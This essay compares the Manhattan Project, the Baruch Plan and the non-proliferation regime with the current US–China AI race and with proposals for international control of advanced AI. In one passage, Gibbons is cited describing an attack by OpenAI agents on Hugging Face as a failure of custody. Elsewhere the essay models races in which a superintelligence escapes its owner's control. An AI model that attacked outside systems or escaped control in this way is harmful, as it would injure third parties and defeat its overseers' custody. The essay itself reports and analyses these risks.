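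American experts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. They pushed for a crash programme to close this "missile gap". An intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had believed in the gap, came to see his part in it as the greatest mistake of his life.

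AI may be easier to misjudge than missiles. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI quite cheaply and that its rivals may then spend heavily chasing technology nobody has. The article's reassurance to Americans that they led in chips, research and talent dates from 2022 and is little evidence of who leads now. Its advice to find out what the other side is doing remains more useful.

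Two mistaken races don't show that races are usually mistaken. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the wartime race mattered because the war would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. This is true, but none of them came close to doing so. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and in 1943 the Soviet one had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

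### What they could have known

The obvious objection to Belfield is that nobody in Washington or London knew in 1942 what Hitler had decided. The Bulletin accepts this and calls the scientists "surely right" to press for a crash programme given how little they knew.

Ord goes further and argues that, even in hindsight, a German bomb was a serious threat. Germany had made a political commitment earlier than the United States. It could have afforded the work, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. Its physicists had understood by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they didn't use the result to ask for a much larger programme, though Werner Heisenberg later realised they could have.

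Ord concludes that it was reasonable to build a bomb to stop Hitler from having the only one. But he admits that German officials saw signs of the American work and sped up their own a little. The Americans falsely believed that Germany was racing them to the bomb, and their project could have started that race.

So the scientists were right to start, but it is harder to defend how little their governments did to find out whether they were still in a race. Ord is puzzled that the United States and Britain spied so little on the German programme, although they went to great lengths to sabotage its supplies. American agents began a serious search on the continent only after the Allied landings in 1944. That November, eight months before the Trinity test, they found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project did not slow down.

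The essayist Gwern thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked at that point what the bomb was now for. He likewise asks people who want to beat China to AGI what the winner would do with it. The winner could share the technology, sell it, threaten China with it, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until Chinese systems caught up. The United States had no settled answer in 1945, and its four-year monopoly brought neither lasting supremacy nor an agreement to control the bomb. Advocates of an AI race should be able to explain why their lead would be worth more.

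### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that an AI race would be a bad idea even if China were racing. In "The Manhattan Trap" (2025) and their essay for AI Frontiers, they start from the premise used to justify a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders also believe this, they should see an American project as a threat to their country's survival, and might sabotage it or go to war. A race also leaves less time to make the system controllable. Success would put enormous power in a few hands, which could destroy the liberal democracy that the project was meant to protect.

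The nuclear arms race gives some idea of the danger. President John F. Kennedy estimated that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of escalating to nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman also think people describe the race as the wrong kind of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. With some invented numbers, the payoffs to one country might be:

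| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 − 16q | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a country racing alone loses control of its superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 6 and a loss of control is worth −10, so the average value of racing alone is 6(1 − q) − 10q, or 6 − 16q.

If q is 5%, racing alone is worth 5.2. This is more than the 4 from mutual restraint, so both countries race and get 1 each. If q is about 19%, racing alone is worth only 3, and a country does better to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

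**4p > 3p + (1 − p)**

which means when p is above one half. Inspections and other ways of building confidence could raise p, but in the first game they wouldn't help unless they also made racing costly.

With these payoffs, the game changes at a q of one in eight. Nobody knows the real threshold or the real q, so the argument should persuade people who already think loss of control is fairly likely but gives others little reason to hold back. It also works only if governments on both sides see the danger, because a country that thinks q is tiny will race even if its rival is cautious.

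Gibbons reaches a similar policy for more practical reasons. The American armed forces work hard to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, which they call surety, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. She treats the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a failure of surety. She thinks advanced AI should be kept under a similar standard of custody if it is as dangerous as its developers claim, and that this may require delaying new models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself. A government can't easily impose such measures while trying to win an AI race.

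### Szilard's attempt to keep the bomb secret

Leo Szilard tried to slow the spread of nuclear knowledge before any government had decided to build a bomb. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, but this had almost no effect.

When Leo Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he planned to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. A bad cold delayed him, and by the time he recovered they had both thought of it themselves. Fermi reluctantly held back his results. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published two papers in *Nature* that spring, one of which included measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week after the second paper, German officials held their first secret meeting on the subject.

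Szilard had more success keeping narrower results secret. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had got this measurement wrong, perhaps because their graphite was impure, and relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped keep them reliant on heavy water. But he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a leading American journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper that explained how to make plutonium.

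Katja Grace, who wrote a detailed case study of Szilard in 2015, describes his campaign as a limited success. He could suppress a technical result that only a few friends knew, but not an idea that had become obvious to every good physicist.

The secrecy itself revealed some information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. In April 1942 one of them, Georgi Flerov, wrote to Stalin, complaining that people dismissed a uranium bomb as too good to be true. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, an online essay about Richard Rhodes's history, quotes the letter. In August 1945 the US government published an official report on the project, then deleted a sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the missing sentence alerted them to a serious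 problem with reactors.

The most useful secret about the bomb may have been that it was possible. Before 1945, a government had to commit vast sums without knowing whether they would be enough. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. AI companies remove the same kind of doubt when they show that a model can do something new, because competitors then know that money spent pursuing the same ability would not be wasted.

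### Soviet spies and the final stage

Soviet intelligence obtained detailed information about British and American bomb research. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the British research at about the time American scientists saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme had a recent batch of about 3,000 pages of documents. Historians often estimate that this intelligence saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

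Ord concludes from the Manhattan Project that researchers have to work on AI safety while they are making AI more powerful. Some people had suggested that a developer could leave safety and control until just before AI reached human-level intelligence, which assumes the developer would have time to stop then. Los Alamos was an isolated wartime laboratory under army guard, yet important ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within roughly two months to two years. An AI company with equally good security might find its rivals just behind it when the time came to work on safety.

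Aschenbrenner also worried about spies, and he wanted far better security partly so that the United States would have a comfortable lead and time to work on safety. If Ord is right, no government should count on keeping such a lead.

The Soviet Union had unusual advantages in recruiting spies, as Ord acknowledges. Many intellectuals in Britain and America sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was then an ally, so its agents could appeal to the good of the world instead of offering money. AI researchers today are less likely to sympathise with a foreign government in this way, but they change jobs often, talk to each other and may believe in open science. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an online commentary on Rhodes's later book about the hydrogen bomb, finds the early Cold War a better match for AI than the Manhattan Project, partly because of the leaks from leading laboratories.

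A stolen bomb design also took years to turn into a weapon. The Soviet Union had the detailed plans by October 1945 but needed nearly four more years to find the uranium, build the plants and test a bomb. Someone who stole a finished AI model could run it as soon as they had enough chips, so there could be less time for late safety work than Ord assumed.

### Protests inside the project

American leaders didn't want the scientists' opinions on what to do with the bomb. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because they were thinking harder about the long-term consequences than the politicians were.

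Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. He was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. American security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason. They thought he was going back to Europe because he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, so his protest could hardly inspire them.

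In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report predicting that Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years however well America kept its secrets, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to agree on international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Philip Morrison, who later helped assemble the Nagasaki bomb, led a group of young physicists at Los Alamos with a similar plan. He told the BBC thirty years later that the plan had been an illusion in wartime, according to La Nación's *El relato de un científico que ayudó a fabricar la bomba atómica*. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reluctantly reported in June 1945 that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

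Szilard then sent President Harry Truman a petition with 70 signatures, dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to consider the risk of an arms race. Truman never saw it. According to Ord, its main result was that Groves moved against Szilard and fired many of the others who had signed.

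By then the project itself had created new reasons to finish it. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb. Investors will ask the same question of AI companies that have spent much more.

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence scientists have. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls did help start the project by bringing the bomb to the attention of governments that had barely heard of fission. But by the summer of 1945, scientists on the project could not get a petition to the president. Scientists had the most influence before governments committed to building the bomb, when only a few people understood the work or could do it.

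### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter of July 2026, has some advantages over Szilard's petition. Its signatories work for private companies in peacetime, and the letter is public, so an executive can't suppress it the way Groves could suppress a secret petition. The letter also came before anyone had built the superintelligence that most worries its critics, whereas Szilard's signatories were objecting to a bomb that was almost ready to drop.

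AI researchers can resign more publicly than Rotblat did. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Philbrick (2026) reports that Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. But one resignation, however public, does little to weaken a company that can hire someone else. A few weeks before Coxon left, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

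Dario Amodei has compared himself to Szilard, and in some ways the comparison is fair. Like Szilard, he warns governments about a technology he understands better than they do. Ivo Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* describes a recent essay in which Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Gibbons notes that in June Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop companies from deploying risky models.

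Szilard had almost no power. He needed Einstein's signature to get the president's attention, and Groves wanted him off the project. Amodei runs one of the companies building advanced AI, so his position is closer to Oppenheimer's or even Groves's than to Szilard's. Szilard could only ask other people to stop, while Amodei can order Anthropic to slow down, though his competitors might carry on without him.

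### Why the builders carried on

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) read Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why scientists who understood the danger kept working on it. He thinks about the same question in AI every day, because many people at the leading companies believe superintelligence might destroy civilisation and are trying to build it anyway.

One reason he found was fear of the enemy. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that a bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and might therefore be unsuitable for Britain to use. They still wanted Britain to build one because Germany might have the same idea, and they thought the best response would be a counter-threat. Daalder sees the same motive in AI developers, who fear that someone else will build advanced AI first. The motive is respectable, but in the nuclear case it should have stopped applying in late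 1944, and hardly anyone left the project then.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed on the project. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Yascha Mounk mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has used Oppenheimer as an example of how the thrill of discovery can be impossible to resist, even for someone worried about the result.

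Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, adds that concern about safety motivated the founding of AI companies, a motive the wartime physicists didn't have in the same form. DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then started OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough left to start Anthropic. Each new company was meant to reduce the danger but also added a competitor.

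Tallarita also thinks that people can understand a catastrophe without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever unlocked the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't expect it to happen. Tallarita admits that he has similarly warned his friends about AI for years without meaningfully changing his own life. The desire for national prestige, which is also on his list, explains less. It helps explain why countries wanted bombs after 1945, but a secret weapon brought no prestige in 1943.

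Inevitability is the reason that most eases people's consciences. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build a bomb sooner or later. He started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he said he had taken them every night since. Tallarita is persuaded by this sense of inevitability and concludes that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is feasible.

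He may be right about "sooner or later", but people could influence the timing. Five great powers worked on the bomb during the war, and only one finished. Ord lists individuals who may have changed the date by a year or more, among them Oliphant, who flew to the United States, and the committee chairman who left the British report in a file. Even if someone will eventually build superintelligence, it matters whether they do it before or after anyone has learned how to control it.

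## International ownership and the Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government had publicly promised to seek international control of them. In November 1945 it had declared with Britain and Canada that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. In December Stalin agreed that a new United Nations commission should study the problem, but nobody had yet explained how control would work.

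James Byrnes, the secretary of state, gave this job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee passed it to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer provided the expertise in physics, and the other three were executives at Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They expected to produce a list of options with the strengths and weaknesses of each, but after about seven weeks they agreed unanimously on the plan now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

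### Why they rejected inspection alone

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that an international agreement to renounce atomic weapons, policed only by inspectors, offered no prospect of security. Most people who had thought about the problem favored such an agreement, and the report's consultants had started from the same idea.

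The technical reason for international ownership was that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. An inspector at a uranium plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended to do with the product. One plant of the kind that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments.

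They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Without them, the agency would fall behind the people it was inspecting, and its inspectors wouldn't know to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Meanwhile, every country would still be running its own mines and reactors, and suspicion about what its neighbours were doing with theirs would be reason enough to start a secret programme.

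### Ownership as an alarm

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence, including medical research and some kinds of power generation.

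International ownership changed what inspectors had to find out. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to track where the ore goes. If only the Authority may mine it, any national uranium mine is a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called the opening of such a mine, or of a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor, a "red light". Other countries could react at once, probably years before a bomb existed.

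The plan depended on two facts: every route to a bomb needed uranium, and rich deposits were rare. The consultants acknowledged this, writing that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. A secret programme would also need several large operations in a row, and hiding all of them is much harder than hiding one. If there were five, for example, and each independently had a 60% chance of staying hidden, the whole programme would have about an 8% chance of escaping notice.

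The Authority would have to defend its line between dangerous and safe work, and the consultants got part of this wrong. They thought it could "denature" uranium and plutonium so that the material would run a reactor but not make a bomb without a major effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say this is not technically possible. That is slightly too strong for uranium, which engineers can dilute until somebody enriches it again, but no similar method makes plutonium safe. The consultants did expect the line to move, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to do its own research, so that it would be the first to know when something safe had become dangerous.

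The consultants also asked what would happen if a country seized the plants on its territory. United Nations guards could do little to stop it. They therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those inside its borders, the others could do the same and nobody would be far ahead. All the big plants were then in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other countries' only protection against these plants was America's peaceful intentions.

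### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and Truman had given him the power to make policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman soon regretted this.

Baruch's most famous change was to add automatic punishment. The consultants had said that a breach would leave other countries time to act, alone or together. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He said a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for long debates. He also wanted to abolish, for atomic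 offences, the veto that each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally use to block action against itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. The Authority would still manage the dangerous plants, but it would no longer have to do all the mining and refining itself.

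The order of the stages, which officials had disagreed about for months, mattered more than either of these changes. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush had suggested sharing basic science first, then setting up inspections, and converting the American bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The State Department's version, a month later, let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. Baruch said that once a system of control, including punishments, was in effective operation, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Until then it would keep them, while the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, as one of its early tasks.

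Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw, having given up very little. The description is fair, but Baruch was not solely to blame. The consultants had also put control of raw materials first and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. They had reassured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position. Soviet readers could conclude from the same passage that a breakdown would leave their country at a disadvantage.

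### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons immediately and destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any. Countries would also pass laws to punish violations within six months, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees under the Security Council would deal with exchanging information and checking compliance, and the veto would stay.

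Critics complained that this left each government to punish itself. Gromyko replied at the end of July that the Security Council could impose sanctions too, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee security. The American consultants had been nearly as sceptical about inspection, but had concluded that an international body should own the plants.

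Much of the public argument was about the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless strategically. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and other countries could have threatened war whatever the voting rules were.

On 31 December 1946 ten countries voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote must have taken place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, as the Carnegie Endowment says, because the Commission had twelve members. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, which had only eleven members then. The adopted report included a ban on atomic weapons, but as part of a complete treaty on control. Gromyko had again demanded an early ban that morning, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

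The Soviet Union's abstention was enough to kill the plan, since a control system without it would have been pointless. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. In mid-1947, Oppenheimer, who had done much to design the plan, asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. When the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work in 1948, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine protested that this would wreck the effort to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. The United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952.

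### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any deal that stopped him from getting one. He fully committed the Soviet Union to its bomb project after Hiroshima, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, documents from Stalin's papers show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable.

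Others blame the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made this case during the talks. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he argued, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The United States also had strong reasons to keep its bombs. Its army was shrinking after the war and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion, and many officials thought the nuclear monopoly gave them diplomatic power.

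These explanations are compatible. Stalin probably would have refused better terms, but the actual terms gave him a respectable reason to refuse, and no one tested how he would respond to a fairer offer. The evidence that he was determined to build a bomb is stronger than the evidence that more generous American terms would have changed his mind.

Secrecy weakened the case for international control by hiding how short the American lead was. In 1944 Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries might catch up within four years, but Groves usually estimated twenty. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which by his count controlled 97% of output at the end of 1945. He couldn't explain this to most of the people who relied on his estimate, so they couldn't check it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.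 Officials who believed Groves had little reason to trade away a monopoly they expected to last until the mid-1960s.

American domestic politics also did some damage. In late 1945 Byrnes left powerful members of Congress out of his plans, and they undermined his efforts. During the first half of 1946, American scientists put most of their political energy into making sure civilians, not the army, ran atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. News of a Soviet spy ring in February and March turned the public against sharing anything, and Truman followed public opinion. By the middle of the year his government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Domestic politics is a weaker explanation than the others, though, because even a united and well-informed American government would have had to persuade Stalin.

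### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies in general, with AI as the main example. They conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Saving it would have taken a much bigger change, such as equal military strength on both sides, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or a more accommodating Soviet leader. They cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been easier to deal with if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

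The idea of international ownership got far enough to offer some encouragement. Plans that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. The United States offered, with conditions, to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. But some of the plan's supporters were cynical, and many dropped it quickly. Groves signed the letter recommending the consultants' report, although he did not believe anyone could enforce a ban on war and wanted America to have "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons if there were to be any.

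Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind several times. In July 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise before the United States cooperated with it. By September, just before he retired, he was urging a direct agreement with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that people who want idealistic policies should look for officials who are about to leave office, since such officials have a legacy to think about and little to lose.

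They admit that all of this comes from a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn from how people formed their beliefs and made decisions during the episode, and not to treat its failure as the main evidence. They also had far better sources on the American side than on the Soviet one. These serious limits make the word "overdetermined" hard to justify, because it is hard to show from one case that removing a cause would have made no difference, especially when much of the Soviet evidence is missing.

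The Baruch Plan's failure shows what a plan for international ownership has to overcome, not that such plans always fail. Several people have proposed similar plans for AI.

### One laboratory for the world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. Everyone else could still build narrow AI systems for particular tasks, much as countries could have used radioactive tracers under the 1946 plan. The member states would support the consortium collectively, which could mean one vote each, a veto for the largest funder, or something in between. They would enforce its monopoly by banning large training runs elsewhere. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and which laws would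 make it work.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that began in late 2024, wants a new treaty organisation to develop and control the most powerful AI and to prevent dangerous development elsewhere. Its model is the American constitutional convention of 1787, where a majority of states could go ahead without unanimous consent. Votes would be weighted by states' size and power, and no state would have a veto. As with Baruch's plan, the organisation would have to enforce the treaty even against its strongest members, and a great power without a veto could still ignore its decisions.

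Both plans try to reproduce the clear warning sign that international ownership was meant to provide in 1946. If only one body may train the most advanced models, anyone else who trains one is in breach, whatever their motives. This is an advantage over a rule that lets every company train such models for good purposes.

But the red light worked for uranium because uranium had few other uses, and AI chips have many. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look from outside much like one that answers customers' questions. An international body would therefore have to own nearly all the world's large data centres or inspect those that others own. Inspection would face the problem that made the American consultants give up on inspection alone, unless monitoring the chips can reveal a large training run.

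The Baruch Plan's protection against seizure would also work poorly for AI. The Authority could spread its reactors around the world so that no country gained much by seizing one. An AI consortium could spread its data centres in the same way, but anyone who broke into one of them might copy the model weights and so obtain the whole product. If the consortium kept everything in one secure place to prevent this, the host country could seize it all.

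The consultants' ideas about staff apply better today. They thought an agency that did interesting research would attract good people, who would recognise new dangers because they were working on the same problems. AI changes at least as fast as nuclear physics did in 1946. Better training methods can let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, so a fixed limit on training runs would soon be out of date. An agency that trains advanced models itself is much more likely to notice this than one that only reads developers' reports.

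### Who goes first

An international AI monopoly would still require a transition from national to international control, which is where the Baruch Plan failed. The leading state doesn't want to give up its lead until it can trust its rival, and the rival doesn't want to accept inspections until the leading state has given something up.

A small calculation shows why the order matters so much. Suppose a country values the finished agreement at V and its position if it stops now at Q. If it takes the next step and the other side then backs out, it ends up with L. Let p be the chance that the other side carries on. Taking the step is worthwhile when

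**pV + (1 − p)L > Q**

which means when p is greater than (Q − L)/(V − L).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose V is 10 and Q is 6. For the Soviet Union in 1946, letting foreigners survey its uranium would have meant losing the secrecy that protected its mines and factories from attack. If the Americans then backed out, it would have been much worse off than before, so let L be −5. The Soviet Union would have needed to be about 73% sure that the Americans would carry on. If a step would leave a country only slightly worse off when the other side backs out, so that L is 5.5, the country needs only about 11% confidence. The survey would also have raised Q for the United States, which could have stopped and kept what it had learned, although a survey that found nothing suspicious might have raised its p as well.

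The calculation suggests that both sides should take small steps at the same time. In AI, two countries could each let the other's inspectors visit one data centre, or agree to stop training runs above some size for six months and resume them if the other side cheats. Handing over a leading developer's model weights or training methods can't be a small step, because the developer can't get them back. The Americans had a less serious version of this problem with nuclear knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a rival at most one year out of five, because the rival would still have to build the plants.

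A freeze on new training is therefore easier to agree on than a transfer of existing models to an international laboratory. But a freeze leaves the leader ahead, and the rival may object to that, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity, and that a treaty should make giving it up politically easier. That is good advice, but ControlAI also describes the power that countries give up in arms control as largely symbolic, when in 1946 that power included the bombs, the uranium and the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

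### Two states and several companies

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas the United States and China are much closer in AI today, which should make an agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength among the conditions that might have saved the Baruch Plan, because equal rivals can make similar concessions at the same time. They also think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and have less directly opposed interests.

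Rough equality helps less if both sides believe that a small lead could become decisive. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If American officials think they are six months ahead, they can trade that lead away with little loss if they consider it trivial, but they will want to keep it if they think it will decide who gets superintelligence, as Groves wanted to keep the twenty-year lead he expected over the Soviet Union.

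Private AI companies mostly make international ownership harder. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could offer to hand them over. Today it would have to buy, seize or close the most advanced parts of several private businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would have reasons to protect what they had built, and so would their investors. Baruch accommodated private mining companies before a civilian nuclear industry existed, and AI companies have far more to defend because AI already earns money and is in use around the world.

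Having several companies helps in one way, because each government can order all the companies in its own country to stop together. No company can safely stop alone, but under such an order the companies would not have to trust one another. The two governments would then have to trust each other. This supports national limits that both countries check much more than it supports a single laboratory that takes over everyone's work.

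Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and AI, reaches a similar view. It suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the weaker measures that followed the creation of the IAEA. The nuclear record partly supports this, but those measures, including the NPT, came after the Soviet Union had its own bombs. They also let both superpowers keep their arsenals, so no country had to be persuaded to give up a lead.

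## The non-proliferation bargain and an IAEA for AI

The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American and Soviet governments formed a tacit partnership because both saw a wave of new nuclear powers coming. They started negotiating in earnest in Geneva in 1965 and had a treaty ready for signature in 1968.

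### What each side promised

The NPT is an exchange:

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and they let the IAEA check their nuclear material.
- The five nuclear powers keep their weapons, but promise not to help anyone else get a bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- All members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and those that have it promise to share it.

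Inspectors can measure uranium, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no test of whether states are pursuing it in good faith. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty has disarmed completely. Any member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

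Peaceful nuclear technology attracted some countries to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but for many the greater benefit was that their neighbours also promised not to build nuclear weapons. A country whose neighbours have renounced the bomb has much less need of one. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the superpowers also protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. They think the treaty worked because stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a pillar of the great powers' foreign policy.

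### What the IAEA can do

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe the IAEA's powers in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and report to a Board of Governors made up of 35 of the 178 member states. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the seats, and the members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board can refer a country to the UN Security Council if it thinks the country is breaking its obligations, and only the Security Council can order sanctions or military action. The agency can't punish anyone itself, and its inspectors can't force their way into a building.

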